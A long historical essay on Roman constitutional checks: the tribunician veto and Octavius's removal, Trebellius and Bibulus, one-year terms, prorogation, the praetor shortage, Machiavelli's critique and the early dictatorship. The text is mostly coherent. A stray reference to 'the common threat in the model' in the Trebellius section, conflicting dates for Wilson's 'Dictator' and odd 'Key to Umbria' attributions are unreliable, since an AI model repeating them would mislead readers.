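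According to Plutarch, Gracchus first invited Octavius to hold a vote on whether Gracchus should stay in office, and promised to retire at once if the people wished it. Octavius refused, so Gracchus put Octavius's own position to the vote. After seventeen of the thirty-five tribes, the assembly's voting groups, had voted for removal, one short of a majority, Gracchus stopped the proceedings, embraced Octavius in front of the crowd and pleaded with him to give in.

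In Plutarch's account, Octavius had tears in his eyes and stood silent for a long time. Then he looked towards the rich men standing together in the crowd and told Gracchus to do what he pleased. The next tribe's vote removed Octavius from office. One of Gracchus's freedmen dragged him from the platform, the crowd rushed at him, and a servant protecting him lost his eyes. In Appian's account, Octavius simply slipped away unnoticed. The assembly elected a replacement and passed the land law, and the first three commissioners were Gracchus, his brother and his father-in-law.

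Neither Plutarch nor Appian explains why Octavius did not veto the motion to remove him, or why none of the other eight tribunes did. The crowd may have deterred them.

### Had Octavius already forfeited his office?

The removal shocked many of Gracchus's supporters, who thought he had insulted the tribunate. He defended himself in a long speech, and Plutarch's *Life of Tiberius Gracchus* gives the arguments Plutarch considered cleverest.

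Gracchus argued that a tribune was sacred and inviolable because he was dedicated to the people and protected them. A tribune who harmed the people, weakened their power and took away their vote had already deprived himself of the office by breaking the conditions on which he had received it. Gracchus conceded that a man who tried to demolish the Capitol or set fire to the naval arsenal would still be a tribune, though a bad one, but he said that one who destroyed the power of the people "is no tribune at all".

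He supported this with comparisons. Since a tribune could drag a consul to prison, he argued, it would be monstrous if the people could not take power from a tribune who was using it against them. The Romans had expelled King Tarquin, although solemn rites had consecrated the kingship, and they buried alive any Vestal virgin, a priestess who tended the sacred fire, if she broke her vows. If a majority of the tribes could elect a tribune, a unanimous vote could surely remove him. He added that tribunes had often resigned, which showed that the office could be separated from the man.

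Much can be said for this. The plebs had created the tribunate for protection against magistrates, and Octavius was using it to stop the plebs from voting at all. Polybius wrote that tribunes were always bound to do what the people decided. In a similar story from Livy, traditionally set in 422 BC, the tribune Hortensius suspected that his colleagues would veto his prosecution of a former consul, and asked whether they meant to take away the people's jurisdiction and subvert the power of the tribunes. Livy's speeches for that period are surely invented, but the idea in this one was clearly respectable.

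The weak point in Gracchus's argument is the claim that Octavius had already lost his office. If he had, Gracchus did not need a vote, and anyone could have ignored the veto. If instead the people could dismiss a tribune whenever they liked, Octavius did not need to have done anything wrong. Gracchus wanted both claims. The forfeiture explained why dragging Octavius off the platform was not sacrilege, but somebody had to decide whether he had forfeited his office, so Gracchus held a vote. Gracchus, whose bill Octavius was blocking, proposed the motion and presided over the assembly that decided it.

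The charge was also too broad. Mommsen points out that Octavius could have answered that opinions differed on how to save Italy, whereas his right to veto was beyond doubt. If blocking a bill that most voters favour harms the people, a tribune may veto only bills that most voters oppose, which they can reject without his help. The comparison with the Vestals fails because a Vestal broke a particular vow, while no rule specified which bills a tribune had to let through. The resignations prove only that a tribune could give up his office, which nobody disputed.

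Gracchus also assumed that the assembly's majority and the Roman people were the same thing. Mouritsen (2017), in *Leaders and Masses in the Roman Republic*, agrees that no Roman ever denied that power belonged to the people, but doubts that the Romans intended their assemblies to give the people direct influence. Mouritsen thinks the assemblies reflected a formal, almost ritualised idea of legitimacy. If that is right, a vote became the people's decision because it had followed the proper steps, which included an opportunity for a veto.

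Tribunes had set a partial precedent by proposing several bills to strip commanders of their imperium, and Bauman has collected the cases. In 209 BC Marcus Claudius Marcellus, accused of mishandling the war against Hannibal, came to Rome and defended himself so well that the people rejected the bill and elected him consul again. He never claimed that they lacked the right to remove him. In 178 a tribune vetoed a similar bill against the consul Aulus Manlius Vulso. Mommsen believed that before Gracchus such bills could apply only to promagistrates, but Bauman argues that they could apply to anyone who held imperium. Bauman finds no clearly successful case before 133. Appian says that a consul lost his command in 137 BC after a defeat in Spain, but Bauman thinks Appian was mistaken.

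Even on Bauman's more generous view, these bills concerned misconduct in war and were meant to end a commander's immunity so that he could be tried. Octavius had no imperium, had commanded nobody, and faced no criminal charge. An objection from 204 BC fits his case rather well. When Fabius Maximus proposed removing Scipio Africanus from his command, Quintus Metellus replied that this would amount to condemning him without a trial. The senate sent a commission to investigate instead, a step nobody took with Octavius.

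The speech may not be entirely genuine. Russell mentions a theory that the remark about the Capitol came from a hostile account of a trial in 132 BC, in which someone asked a friend of Gracchus a leading question about burning the Capitol down. The rest suits the situation well enough, and the speech is at least what later readers believed Gracchus had argued.

Gracchus had found a real defect, since one tribune should not have been able to hold up a popular law until the year ran out, but his solution was worse. Devereaux judges that Gracchus used the tribunate's powers against custom, if not against the law, and that Romans had reason to fear he was becoming a kind of tyrant. After 133 a tribune's veto was secure only as long as his opponent could not find the eighteen tribes needed to vote him out. A tribune could still stop an unpopular consul, but he risked his own office if he vetoed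 a popular politician who could fill the Forum with supporters.

Appian reports that Gracchus's enemies looked forward to making him sorry once he was a private citizen. He sought a second term, and a group of senators killed him, although he was still a tribune and therefore inviolable.

### Trebellius gives way

Sulla cut back the tribunes' powers in 81 BC, but the consuls of 70 restored them. Three years later the tribune Aulus Gabinius proposed a huge command against the pirates of the Mediterranean, which everyone expected Pompey to receive. The fullest account is in the *Roman History* of Cassius Dio, a senator of the early third century AD. According to Dio, the senators hated the idea so much that they nearly killed Gabinius in the senate house. A crowd then rushed at the senators, who fled, and the consul Piso would have died if Gabinius had not interceded for him.

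The leading senators stopped speaking out and tried to persuade the other nine tribunes to oppose the bill. Seven stayed silent because they feared the crowd, and only Lucius Trebellius and Lucius Roscius were willing to oppose it. This closely resembles the common threat in the model, since all nine men had a veto and the same good reason not to use it.

On the day of the vote, Trebellius asked to speak, and when he was refused, he tried to stop the voting. According to Cassius Dio, Gabinius then postponed the vote about Pompey and proposed that Trebellius be removed as tribune. Seventeen tribes voted in favour, and the eighteenth was about to do the same when Trebellius gave up. Roscius did not dare to speak, so he held up his hand to suggest that the people choose two commanders instead of one. Dio claims that the crowd roared so loudly that a crow flying overhead fell as if struck by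 lightning.

The crow is not the only reason to be cautious about Dio. Lindholmer (2018), in *Reading Diachronically*, argues that Dio arranged this whole book to present political competition as the main destructive force in the late Republic, which gave him a motive for making the scene as ugly as possible. The core of his account is still plausible. Gracchus had removed his opponent and then needed a long speech to calm his own supporters. Gabinius achieved the same result by threatening removal, and Trebellius kept his office by withdrawing his veto.

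### Bibulus stays at home

Julius Caesar and Marcus Calpurnius Bibulus were consuls together in 59 BC. They had been colleagues as aediles in 65 and as praetors in 62, and they loathed each other. Caesar had a private pact with Pompey and the rich former consul Marcus Licinius Crassus, while most of the senate's leaders backed Bibulus. When Caesar put a land bill to the voters, Bibulus tried to forbid it, which under the old rule should have been enough to stop it.

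Caesar's supporters drove Bibulus out of the Forum and broke the fasces of his lictors, and the bill passed. Bibulus stayed in his house for the rest of the year and issued edicts announcing that he was watching the sky for omens, which in theory prevented any assembly from meeting lawfully. He was stretching a familiar device. In *On the Laws*, Cicero praises the auspices because they gave magistrates a respectable way to postpone harmful assemblies. Caesar ignored the announcements, and people joked that the consuls that year were Julius and Caesar.

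In *La actividad consular de Bíbulo ante la transgresión constitucional*, Heredia Chimeno (2020) treats the episode as a breach of collegiality by Caesar and his allies, who used the voters, violence and the threat of an army to push the senate aside. Bibulus could still postpone the elections, according to one modern reconstruction cited in the paper, but he could do very little else.

Morstein-Marx (2021), in *Caesar's First Consulship*, puts much more of the blame on Bibulus and his ally Cato, a great-grandson of the Cato who was consul in 195. Morstein-Marx argues that they had pushed obstruction far beyond its customary limits, and that modern scholars have been too willing to accept their claim to be defending tradition. He also considers it too simple to say that Caesar imposed his will on the assemblies by force.

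The earlier record gives Morstein-Marx some support. Consuls had almost never vetoed each other, and Scaevola in 95 BC had stopped only a single parade. Bibulus was not following any established practice when he tried to halt all public business for months from his house. But this does not excuse the earlier attack in the Forum. Bibulus had gone there in person to oppose a particular bill, as a colleague was supposed to do, and Caesar's men threw him out before he retreated to his house.

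Caesar's measures remained formally valid, although Bibulus and some other senators went on disputing their legitimacy.

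## One-year terms, and the commands extended beyond them

Caesar and Bibulus both left the consulship at the end of 59 BC. However badly two consuls got on, they shared office for only a year. Their term ended without anyone having to act, whereas a veto required a tribune whom the crowd had not frightened into silence.

Consuls and praetors held office for one year, but wars often lasted longer. From 327 BC the Romans kept some commanders in the field after their year in office had ended, a practice called prorogation. Such a commander was a promagistrate, acting "in place of" a consul or praetor. By the first century BC most provincial governors were promagistrates.

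### Stopping a man from coming straight back

A one-year term does little to limit power if the holder can win the next election. A law that Roman tradition dated to 342 BC required ten years between terms in the same office. The Romans suspended it in 217, when Hannibal was in Italy and they wanted experienced generals. Quintus Fabius Maximus was consul in 215, 214 and 209. The rule came back into force after the war, and Lepidus, the censor who named himself first speaker of the senate, had to wait from 187 until 175 for his second consulship.

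In 152 BC the voters gave Marcus Claudius Marcellus a third consulship to fight a war in Spain, only three years after his second. Soon afterwards a law banned second consulships.

Rules about age and the order of offices took longer to pass. In the 180s Marcus Pinarius, probably a tribune, proposed minimum ages for the magistracies, and a former consul argued against him in public. Brennan explains that leading senators opposed such laws because unregulated careers left more room for patronage and private influence. In 180 BC the tribune Lucius Villius finally got one passed, and his family took the extra name Annalis, from the Latin for "year", in memory of it. Its essentials remained in force until about 46 BC.

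By Cicero's day a man usually became quaestor at about 30 and could not be consul before about 42. Someone who held four one-year offices over that period, each as early as he could, would be out of office for about nine of the thirteen years.

### Trial after office

A former magistrate could also face prosecution. According to Brennan, commanders had very rarely been convicted for what they did in the field, and the usual charge was treason after a heavy loss of Roman troops. The first trial for extortion in a province came in 171 BC, after envoys from Spain complained about former governors. A law of 149 created a standing court for such cases. In the late 120s Gaius Gracchus, the brother of Tiberius, replaced its senatorial jurors with men from outside the senate.

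The Romans had reason to worry about governors enriching themselves. Drogula argues in *Commanders and Command in the Roman Republic and Early Empire* that praetors in settled provinces had fewer chances to win glory and more opportunities for improper profit.

A former magistrate's enemies could sometimes punish him without going to court. In 169 BC the tribune Publius Rutilius quarrelled with the two censors, and they used their powers against him within days of his leaving office. Brennan suspects that the family still remembered this in 135 BC, when another Publius Rutilius, probably a nephew, was tribune and ordered the former consul Gaius Hostilius Mancinus out of the senate. The son of one of the censors of 169 was now a censor himself and had kept Mancinus on the senate's roll. The other's son, Tiberius Gracchus, had been Mancinus's quaestor.

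As consul in 137 BC, Mancinus let the people of Numantia, a city in Spain, trap his army, and he saved his men by agreeing to a treaty. The Romans rejected the treaty and handed Mancinus over, stripped and bound, but the Numantines refused to take him. When he came home and returned to the senate, Rutilius claimed that he was no longer a citizen, and a court apparently agreed. Mancinus later recovered his citizenship through a law and reportedly became praetor again. He also put up a statue of himself, naked and in bonds.

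Quintus Pompeius, who had made an agreement with the same city two years before Mancinus and then denied it, escaped punishment. Brennan attributes this to his vigorous defence and personal influence. A consul could therefore expect to be held to account in some way after his year in office, but how severely depended heavily on his friends.

The law of about 100 BC from Knidos made a governor immune from prosecution until he returned to Rome, if its editors have restored a damaged phrase correctly. Each extra year in a province therefore postponed any trial.

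### Rivals waiting for their turn

The men who hoped to hold office next had the strongest interest in the one-year term. In Brennan's account, the pressure for regular succession in the provinces came from within the ruling class, because every extension in a desirable province kept a newly elected magistrate out of it. In the middle of the second century BC, about six provinces got a new governor in a typical year.

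Commanders knew that a successor might soon arrive. In the late Republic, most commanders of armed provinces had their soldiers hail them as *imperator*, "victorious general". In every case historians can date, this happened within a few months of the commander's arrival. Brennan thinks they were protecting themselves against early replacement, since the title was the first step towards a triumph.

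Handovers could be very unpleasant. Cicero said that when Appius Claudius was leaving Sardinia as governor, he wanted his successor to fail so that people would remember his own time more fondly, and that this was perfectly normal. In 51 BC Cicero had to take over Cilicia, in what is now southern Turkey, from Appius. He wrote months ahead to beg for an easy transition, but Appius lingered in the province and held court in competition with him.

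One-year terms were a poor way to run a province, and there was no permanent staff to make up for the turnover. But they meant that any governor who tried to stay on would be opposed by rivals who wanted his job, whether or not they cared about constitutional principles.

### Marius and the consulship

Voters set aside the rules against repeating an office after the defeat at Arausio in 105 BC, which seemed to leave Italy open to the Cimbri and Teutones. They elected Marius consul for 104, although he had held the office only three years earlier and was still in Africa. Plutarch's *Caius Marius* (translated 1920) reports that the law forbade the election both because Marius was absent and because the required interval had not passed. The people refused to listen to those who objected and, according to Plutarch, would not consider the candidates from noble or wealthy families.

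The voters had a precedent, though it was a much smaller exception. In 147 BC the Romans had made Scipio Aemilianus consul before the legal age so that he could finish the war against Carthage, which Rome was already winning. According to Plutarch, the voters thought that fear of losing their own city was a better reason to break the law than the wish to destroy someone else's had been.

The Romans could have extended Marius's existing command, but electing him consul again gave him a much better claim to direct the war. The two generals at Arausio had failed to cooperate, and a promagistrate defending Italy might have had to argue with a new consul every year.

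Plutarch says that Marius celebrated a triumph for his African war on 1 January 104 BC, his first day in office. He walked into the senate in his triumphal robes, noticed that the senators were offended, and went out to change. The northern peoples did not invade that year because they had turned towards Spain. Marius used the time to train his soldiers in running and long marches, and made them carry their own baggage and cook their own food. Plutarch thought the most important benefit of the delay was that the soldiers learned what sort of man Marius was.

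The bar on repeated consulships had stopped only men whom the voters could do without. They re-elected Marius for 103, 102 and 101 BC, and in the last two of those years he defeated the Teutones and then the Cimbri. They elected him again for 100, although the danger had passed.

### Until the war with the Greeks was over

Prorogation, the extension of a command beyond its one-year term, began in 327 BC. The consul Quintus Publilius Philo was blockading Palaepolis, a Greek town next to Naples, while his colleague Lucius Cornelius Lentulus led a second army against the Samnites, a people of the mountains inland. The elections were close, and Publilius expected to capture the town any day. *The History of Rome* reports that the tribunes, by arrangement with the senate's leaders, asked the people to let Publilius continue in place of a consul after his term ended, until the war with the Greeks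 was over. Cornelius received the same extension.

The date on which consuls took office may have made the problem worse. Livy says that two years earlier they had taken office on 1 July. If the date was similar in 327, Publilius's term ran out in the middle of the fighting season.

The extension was to last until the task was finished, with no fixed end date, which must have seemed a tight limit when everyone thought it nearly was. But disputes delayed the elections, and Palaepolis had still not fallen when new consuls took office. Eventually two of its leading citizens tricked the Samnite garrison and let the Romans in. Livy notes that Publilius was the first to have his command extended and the first to celebrate a triumph after his term had ended.

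An extension of this kind also gave the commander some influence over its length. A general who wanted to stay could fail to finish.

The next known extension went to Quintus Fabius Maximus Rullianus in 307, twenty years later. Prorogation became routine only as the Samnite Wars continued. In 296 and 295 the Romans extended several commands at once and also gave imperium to four private citizens.

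Brennan recounts that in 295 a consul, about to sacrifice himself to the gods by charging into the enemy, handed his insignia to a former consul beside him. The former consul fought on with a praetor's authority, although he had not been elected to any office that year. Such grants of authority kept experienced men in charge of armies without adding more yearly magistrates.

### Scipio goes to Spain without an office

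A larger step came during the war with Hannibal. In 211 BC the Carthaginians killed the two Roman commanders in Spain, the brothers Publius and Gnaeus Scipio. Gaius Claudius Nero, who would later leave his own provincia to help destroy Hasdrubal, replaced them. He trapped Hasdrubal in Spain but let him escape. The senate decided to replace Nero but could not agree on a successor.

According to Vervaet (2012), in *The Praetorian Proconsuls of the Roman Republic (211–52 BCE)*, the senate then told the consuls to have the centuriate assembly choose a commander, probably in the hope of getting a mature one and avoiding popular agitation. Only Publius's son, the future Scipio Africanus, came forward. He was 24 and had been neither praetor nor consul. All the centuries, the assembly's voting groups, chose him.

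Several senior senators then objected, and Scipio had to defend his appointment at a public meeting. He kept the command, but the senate sent an older former praetor, Marcus Junius Silanus, to Spain with him.

Historians disagree about how much power Silanus had. Livy wrote a speech in which Scipio tells his soldiers that Silanus came to Spain with the same imperium as his own. Vervaet accepts this and concludes that the senate had raised Silanus to the level of a consul. Mommsen thought Livy was mistaken, and Brennan also believes Silanus had only a praetor's imperium. One phrase in a speech is thin evidence, but Vervaet fairly points out that Livy usually plays down Silanus to make Scipio look better, so he had little reason to invent the detail.

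The historian Blösel, whose theory Vervaet discusses, doubts that the election took place. Blösel argues that Scipio was the senate's favourite from the start and received his command through an ordinary vote of the plebs. In this theory, the story that the people chose a young hero over the senators' objections came later, from supporters of Pompey who wanted a precedent for his commands in the 60s BC. Vervaet replies that the sources show a split among the senators themselves, and that the emergency explains the unusual vote. Vervaet's version seems more plausible, since a senate that could not agree on a general might well have left the decision to the voters. But Blösel's theory is a useful warning that later politicians had good reasons to embellish such stories.

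Whatever the details of his appointment, Scipio commanded a large army without holding a magistracy. The Romans kept some distinction between such men and magistrates, since a private citizen with imperium could not celebrate a triumph. After Scipio left Spain in 206, other private citizens commanded there until 197, when the Romans created two new praetorships for the Spanish provinces and so had enough magistrates to stop appointing private citizens.

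### The senate stops asking the people

Publilius had needed a vote of the people to stay in command. Brennan finds that the senate scrupulously held such votes for the regular provinces until at least the middle of the 190s BC. Then, perhaps by the 170s, it seems to have stopped holding them and extended commands on its own. The Romans still called the procedure *prorogatio*, although it no longer included a *rogatio*, a bill put to the people.

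Brennan can only speculate about how the senate managed to extend commands without a popular vote, but it had led Rome through seventeen years of war with Hannibal and had enormous prestige. The change also saved time. Rome by then had provinces in Spain, so distant that a second year there was often unavoidable, and a popular vote on each governor must have seemed a formality.

Rowe's 2001 review of Brennan's *The Praetorship in the Roman Republic* quotes Polybius's observation that control over extensions of command let the senate decide whether a general finished what he had begun. This power gave ambitious commanders a strong reason to stay on good terms with the senate.

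At first the senate used its new freedom with restraint. Brennan thinks that until 146 BC it aimed to have a new governor every year wherever this was practical. The senators who voted on extensions included rivals who wanted the posts and friends of those rivals, so they had no wish to be generous.

Extending a command had become an ordinary administrative decision, and nobody had to explain to an assembly why a man whose term had ended should keep an army. Rowe points out that the people overruled the senate more often after the Gracchi.

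### Too few praetors

For a long time the Romans added praetors when they added provinces. They created a second praetor for the city in about 247 BC, two more for Sicily and Sardinia in about 228, and two for Spain in 197. Six praetors then covered two city courts and four provinces, so a praetor stayed beyond his year only for convenience.

In 146 BC the Romans acquired Macedonia and Africa but did not increase the number of praetors elected each year. They now had eight praetorian posts but only six new praetors a year. Promagistrates could not run the city courts, so the shortage fell on the provinces. Rowe, following the historian Badian, treats this as the point when prorogation became routine.

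A calculation shows how the gap grew. If the Romans had to keep *P* posts filled and elected *N* new praetors each year, the average praetor had to serve *P*/*N* years in total. With eight posts and six praetors, that was about 1.3 years. The table uses Brennan's dates for the provinces.

| Date | Praetors elected each year | City posts | Provinces | Average years of service needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
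| 197 BC | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 146 BC | 6 | 2 | 6 | 1.3 |
| 122 BC | 6 | 3 | 7 | 1.7 |
| 82 BC | 6 | about 6 | 10 | about 2.7 |
| 52 BC | 8 | 8 | 14 | 2.75 |

The third city post for a praetor in 122 BC was the extortion court, which Brennan's *The Praetorship in the Roman Republic* identifies as a severe strain on the old system. The court was meant to punish governors who abused their provinces, but it occupied a praetor who could have replaced a governor. By 82 the city courts alone could occupy all six praetors, which left nobody in his year of office to govern any of the ten provinces.

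The table leaves out the consuls, who took some of the provinces and so eased the shortage. Sulla raised the number of praetors to eight in 81 BC. If all eight praetors and both consuls went to a province after a year in Rome, they supplied ten governors a year, exactly enough for the ten provinces.

Rome then added Cyrene, Crete, Bithynia and Syria. With fourteen provinces and ten possible governors each year, the average stay abroad had to rise to 1.4 years. Men could also refuse a province, as Cicero did after his consulship. If three of the ten refused, the other seven had to average two years.

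Some terms were much longer than these averages. Rowe lists Gaius Sentius, who governed Macedonia from 93 to 87 BC, and Verres, who had Sicily from 73 to 71. Cicero's brother Quintus also received repeated extensions in Asia. Brennan believes the senate tried to keep the most attractive provinces, such as Sicily and Asia, on yearly terms even after 146. Verres and Quintus held those two provinces for longer, so any such policy had evidently lapsed by their time. Brennan admits in the longer study that few provinces show a sustained pattern of yearly succession.

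Because of the shortage, commanders also increasingly went home before a successor arrived and left a subordinate in charge. Brennan finds quaestors, whom the voters had elected to look after money, running large provinces alone for long periods.

### Why the Romans did not elect more

The obvious remedy was to elect more praetors. Brennan argues that the senators resisted this to limit competition for the consulship. From about 196 BC only former praetors could become consul. With six praetors and two consuls a year, about one praetor in three could go on to the consulship. Electing eight praetors would have reduced this to one in four, and electing sixteen, enough to fill every post in 82 BC, would have reduced it to one in eight.

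Brennan infers this motive from what the Romans did and calls it only apparent, but the timing supports him quite well. The last increase in the number of praetors for more than a century came in 197, almost exactly when the praetorship became a requirement for the consulship. Before then, an extra praetor mainly helped share the work, but afterwards he was also a potential candidate for consul.

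A short-lived law from about 180 BC also suggests that commands were extended because there were too few magistrates. It cut the number of praetors to four in alternate years, although there were still six posts to fill. In the first year with only four, more than thirty years before the shortage of 146, the senate extended the commands of both governors in Spain because it was two praetors short.

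If Brennan is right, the senators knowingly weakened the one-year term to protect another limit on power. Their concern was reasonable, because fierce competition for the consulship could lead to bribery and dangerous debts, but they were also protecting their own families' chances of winning the office. The provincials had no vote on the question, though they had to live under tired or greedy governors for an extra year or two.

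### Did long commands ruin Rome?

In his *Discourses* on Livy, written in the early sixteenth century, the Florentine writer Machiavelli blamed the fall of the Republic on conflicts over land laws and the extension of commands (prorogation). He makes this argument in a chapter titled *That prolonged commands brought Rome to servitude*, beginning with the early consul Lucius Quinctius Cincinnatus. When the plebs extended their tribunes' terms, the senate responded by trying to extend his consulship. Cincinnatus refused, telling the senators to discredit bad examples instead of adding worse ones.

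Machiavelli accepts that the senate meant well when it extended Publilius's command in 327 BC, but argues that the decision eventually enslaved Rome. The farther the armies went, the more necessary extensions seemed. As a result, fewer men learned to command, and soldiers who served under one general for years came to look only to him and ignore the senate. This allowed Marius, Sulla and Caesar to find followers against the state. Machiavelli concedes that without prorogation the Romans might have built their empire more slowly, but thinks they would have kept their freedom longer. In another chapter, *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic*, he again blames the length of commands rather than the title of dictator.

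The dates fit this argument poorly. No Roman general turned his army on the city in the 239 years between Publilius's extension and Sulla's march on Rome in 88 BC, including the 58 years after extensions became routine in 146. Sulla, who led this first march, was a consul in his ordinary year of office.

Marius is a better example, but his five years with the northern army came from repeated elections rather than extensions of his command. His case shows the danger of leaving soldiers with one man for a long time, whatever the legal basis. Caesar fits best, since he had commanded in Gaul for about nine years when he invaded Italy.

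Scipio Africanus had commanded for just as long, and his career suggests that long command alone did not bind soldiers to their general. He led armies in Spain, Sicily and Africa almost without a break from 210 to 201 BC, first as a private citizen, then as consul, and then with his command extended. Although he was young, enormously popular and undefeated, some of his troops mutinied in 206. After beating Hannibal, he came home and gave up his army. When political enemies later attacked him and his brother in the courts, he withdrew from Rome and did not call on his veterans.

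Machiavelli's claim that fewer men learned to command also needs qualification. Prorogation reduces the number of trained commanders only if it keeps out someone who would otherwise have had the post. After 146 BC many governors stayed on because no new praetor was available, so a stricter deadline would not have been enough to replace them without another election. Marius's consulships did keep others out, since he held five of the ten consulships filled from 104 to 100.

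Only his argument about opportunity still holds. A general with a one-year command had little time to win his soldiers' loyalty or make them rich, and a long command gave him time for both. For more than two centuries few men tried to exploit this, partly because the senate could refuse the next extension and many senators wanted to. A command that a jealous senate had to renew every year was much safer than one whose full length the voters had fixed in advance.

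The Romans also had more options than the two Machiavelli gives them, long commands or a smaller empire. They could have kept the empire and most of the one-year terms by electing more magistrates, as they had done for Sicily, Sardinia and Spain. In 146 BC this would have required two more praetors a year, with the drawback that two more men would have hoped to become consul.

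## The dictatorship as a temporary emergency office

Long before prorogation became routine, the Romans could appoint a dictator as an additional commander when the year's consuls were not enough. A consul named the dictator, who outranked every other magistrate, dealt with one stated problem and then resigned. According to Wilson's *Dictator* (2021), the Romans used the office at least 85 times in three centuries. The last of these dictators held office in 202 BC, and none of them seized control of the state.

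The word "dictator" owes its modern meaning mostly to Sulla and Julius Caesar, who revived the title in the first century BC. Devereaux regards theirs as effectively a new office with an old name. The distinction is sensible, since neither man came to power the way earlier dictators had.

### How the Romans made a dictator

The senate usually judged whether Rome needed a dictator and, if so, advised the consuls to name one. Devereaux knows of only one time the consuls refused, in 431 BC, and the tribunes eventually made them give way. The consuls still could not agree on a name, so they drew lots to decide who would choose.

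A consul could name almost anyone dictator except himself. If he wanted the office, he had to persuade his colleague to name him. Most dictators were former consuls, but no rule required this. In 249 BC the senate told the consul Publius Claudius Pulcher to name a dictator because he had bungled a campaign, and he angrily chose Claudius Glicia, his former slave. Glicia had to resign, but his name went into the official list because the nomination had been valid.

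Each dictator had a stated task, his *causa*. The most common was "for the business to be done", which in practice meant fighting a war. Other dictators held elections while both consuls were away, dealt with civil unrest or performed religious duties. In 216 BC, after many senators had died fighting Hannibal at Cannae, Marcus Fabius Buteo became dictator to fill the empty seats in the senate.

The dictatorship was less exceptional than its reputation. In the Second Samnite War the Romans used fourteen dictators in 23 years. Many seem to have been spare magistrates who took on work the consuls had no time for. Dictators won only about five of the 75 or so triumphs between 363 and 264 BC, so the consuls evidently kept the best commands for themselves.

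A new dictator chose a deputy, called the master of the horse. Outside the city the dictator had twenty-four lictors and his deputy six. The dictator could not dismiss his deputy, whose office ended when the dictator resigned. In 217 BC the people forced Quintus Fabius Maximus, who was dictator against Hannibal, to accept Marcus Minucius as his master of the horse, and later gave Minucius equal power. Minucius soon led his half of the army into trouble, and Fabius had to rescue him.

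### What the other magistrates could still do

The consuls, praetors and tribunes stayed in office under a dictator. Cicero's *On the Laws* implies that they did not, but Devereaux considers this a mistake. The dictator could give the other magistrates orders, but he depended on their cooperation. He needed an assembly to pass his bills and the senate's approval to take money from the treasury.

Historians disagree about whether a tribune could stop a dictator. Van den Berge, in *Roman Dictatorship*, accepts the view that no magistrate could veto a dictator's decisions and that citizens could not appeal against them. Devereaux thinks the tribunes remained outside the dictator's power and could have blocked an attempt to take over the state.

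The stories about individual dictators support Devereaux's view. In 353 BC the dictator Titus Manlius wanted both of the next consuls to be patricians, although the law now gave plebeians a claim to one of the places. The tribunes refused to let him hold the elections. Key to Umbria's *Titus Manlius Imperiosus Torquatus* recounts from Livy that Manlius resigned before anyone had voted. The story would make little sense if a dictator could have ignored the tribunes.

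Dictators also had little to gain by staying, since the term was short and a man earned more credit by solving the problem quickly and making a show of leaving. Cincinnatus, who had earlier refused to extend his consulship, reportedly gave up one dictatorship after fifteen days in 458 BC. In 494 Manius Valerius defeated a foreign enemy and then urged the senate to compromise with the plebs. When it refused, he told the senators that he could not settle a domestic quarrel with a dictator's powers and resigned to public applause.

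Devereaux adds that a dictator's soldiers were citizens serving for a short time, and he would have had to persuade them to abolish their own voting assemblies. There was also little time for anything to go wrong. Even if all 85 dictatorships had lasted six months, they would have totaled about 42 years out of 300, and many ended within days or weeks.

### How good the record is

Wilson's *Dictator* (2022) found that in 66 cases, only one dictator tried to stay in office beyond his mandate, according to a review in *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*. The total is presumably smaller than 85 because we know little more than the names of some dictators.

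No historian of Rome whose work survives saw one of the old dictators in office. Even Polybius was born only around the time the office fell out of use. Livy knew two accounts of who the first dictator was. According to the review, general descriptions of the office also often contradict the detailed stories about what dictators did.

The records are unreliable even for the fourth century BC. Key to Umbria's *Dictatorship Clavi Figendi Causa* compares Livy with the *fasti Capitolini*, an inscribed list of magistrates from the time of Augustus. For 331 BC they differ slightly on the dictator's name and also differ on his deputy. For 313 the sources differ on whether Gaius Poetelius became dictator to fight the Samnites or to perform a ritual, and one writer names a different dictator. The dictator of 263 appears only in the list. No story survives against him, so he is easily counted among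 the dictators who behaved well, but we cannot tell whether he did.

Later politics affected these accounts too. In *The Tyranny of Dictatorship* (2007), Kalyvas traces the modern habit of treating dictators as tyrants back to Dionysius and Appian, who both wrote after Sulla and Caesar. This gives a reason to distrust the gloomier descriptions of the office. It also makes the good record a little more believable, since writers who expected dictators to be tyrants would have welcomed early examples.

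Even with perfect records, 66 cases are too few to prove that misconduct was extremely rare. If each dictator independently had a 7% chance of overstaying, the chance of finding no more than one offender would be 0.93<sup>66</sup> + 66 × 0.07 × 0.93<sup>65</sup>, or about 5%. The true rate could therefore have been several times the one in 66 that Wilson found.

The claim that no dictator before Sulla took over the state is much safer. A successful takeover would have interrupted the yearly elections and left traces in every later account, while a dictator who stayed an extra week in 380 BC might have left no trace.

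### Six months, or until the task was done

Devereaux gives the usual rule that a dictator served for six months or until he finished his task, whichever came first. Mommsen's version was stricter. Van den Berge explains that Mommsen believed a dictator had to step down when the consul who named him left office, and after six months at the latest.

Wilson denies that there was a working six-month rule. Livy and Dionysius mention the limit for the first dictators, but Wilson thinks it fell out of use because those men set a different precedent by resigning as soon as they had finished their task. Some later dictators served longer than six months. The legal historian Marc de Wilde, whose work van den Berge summarises, finds six clear cases among 94 recorded dictators and no sign that anybody complained about them.

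Those six cases are good evidence against a strict limit, because openly breaking one ought to have caused a quarrel. The other 88 prove very little, since most tasks would have taken less than six months anyway. Wilson also argues that Sulla would not have risked invalidating his own acts by staying too long. This argument is weak because Sulla had captured Rome with an army and received his title through a special law, so the old six-month custom was unlikely to worry him.

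Buteo, the dictator who filled the senate in 216 BC, reportedly complained that he had received power for six months although he had no war to fight. His complaint suggests that six months was a familiar term for a military dictator but seemed wrong for a smaller job. Six months was probably the longest people expected a dictator to need, and they treated the completion of his task as the real limit.

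The dictator himself initially decided when his task was finished. Publilius's extended command in 327 BC had the same weakness, but a dictator usually worked closer to Rome, where the tribunes could tell him it was time to leave office.

### The dictator who came to drive a nail

Lucius Manlius, the father of the dictator of 353 BC, was the only dictator in Wilson's set who tried to outstay his mandate. By 363 Rome had been suffering from an epidemic for about two years. The Tiber then flooded the Circus, and the Romans took this as a sign that the gods were still angry. Some old men remembered hearing that an earlier epidemic had eased after a dictator drove a nail, so the senate asked for a dictator to do it again.

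The ritual was apparently much older. According to an inscription in the temple of Jupiter on the Capitol, the chief magistrate was to fasten a nail there every September, perhaps to count the years. Manlius's whole task would have taken a day or two.

Manlius wanted to fight the Hernici, a neighbouring people, and behaved as if that were his task. According to Livy, he began to conscript an army and flogged or imprisoned men who did not answer to their names. All the tribunes resisted him together, and he resigned. Livy did not know whether he resigned willingly or they forced him.

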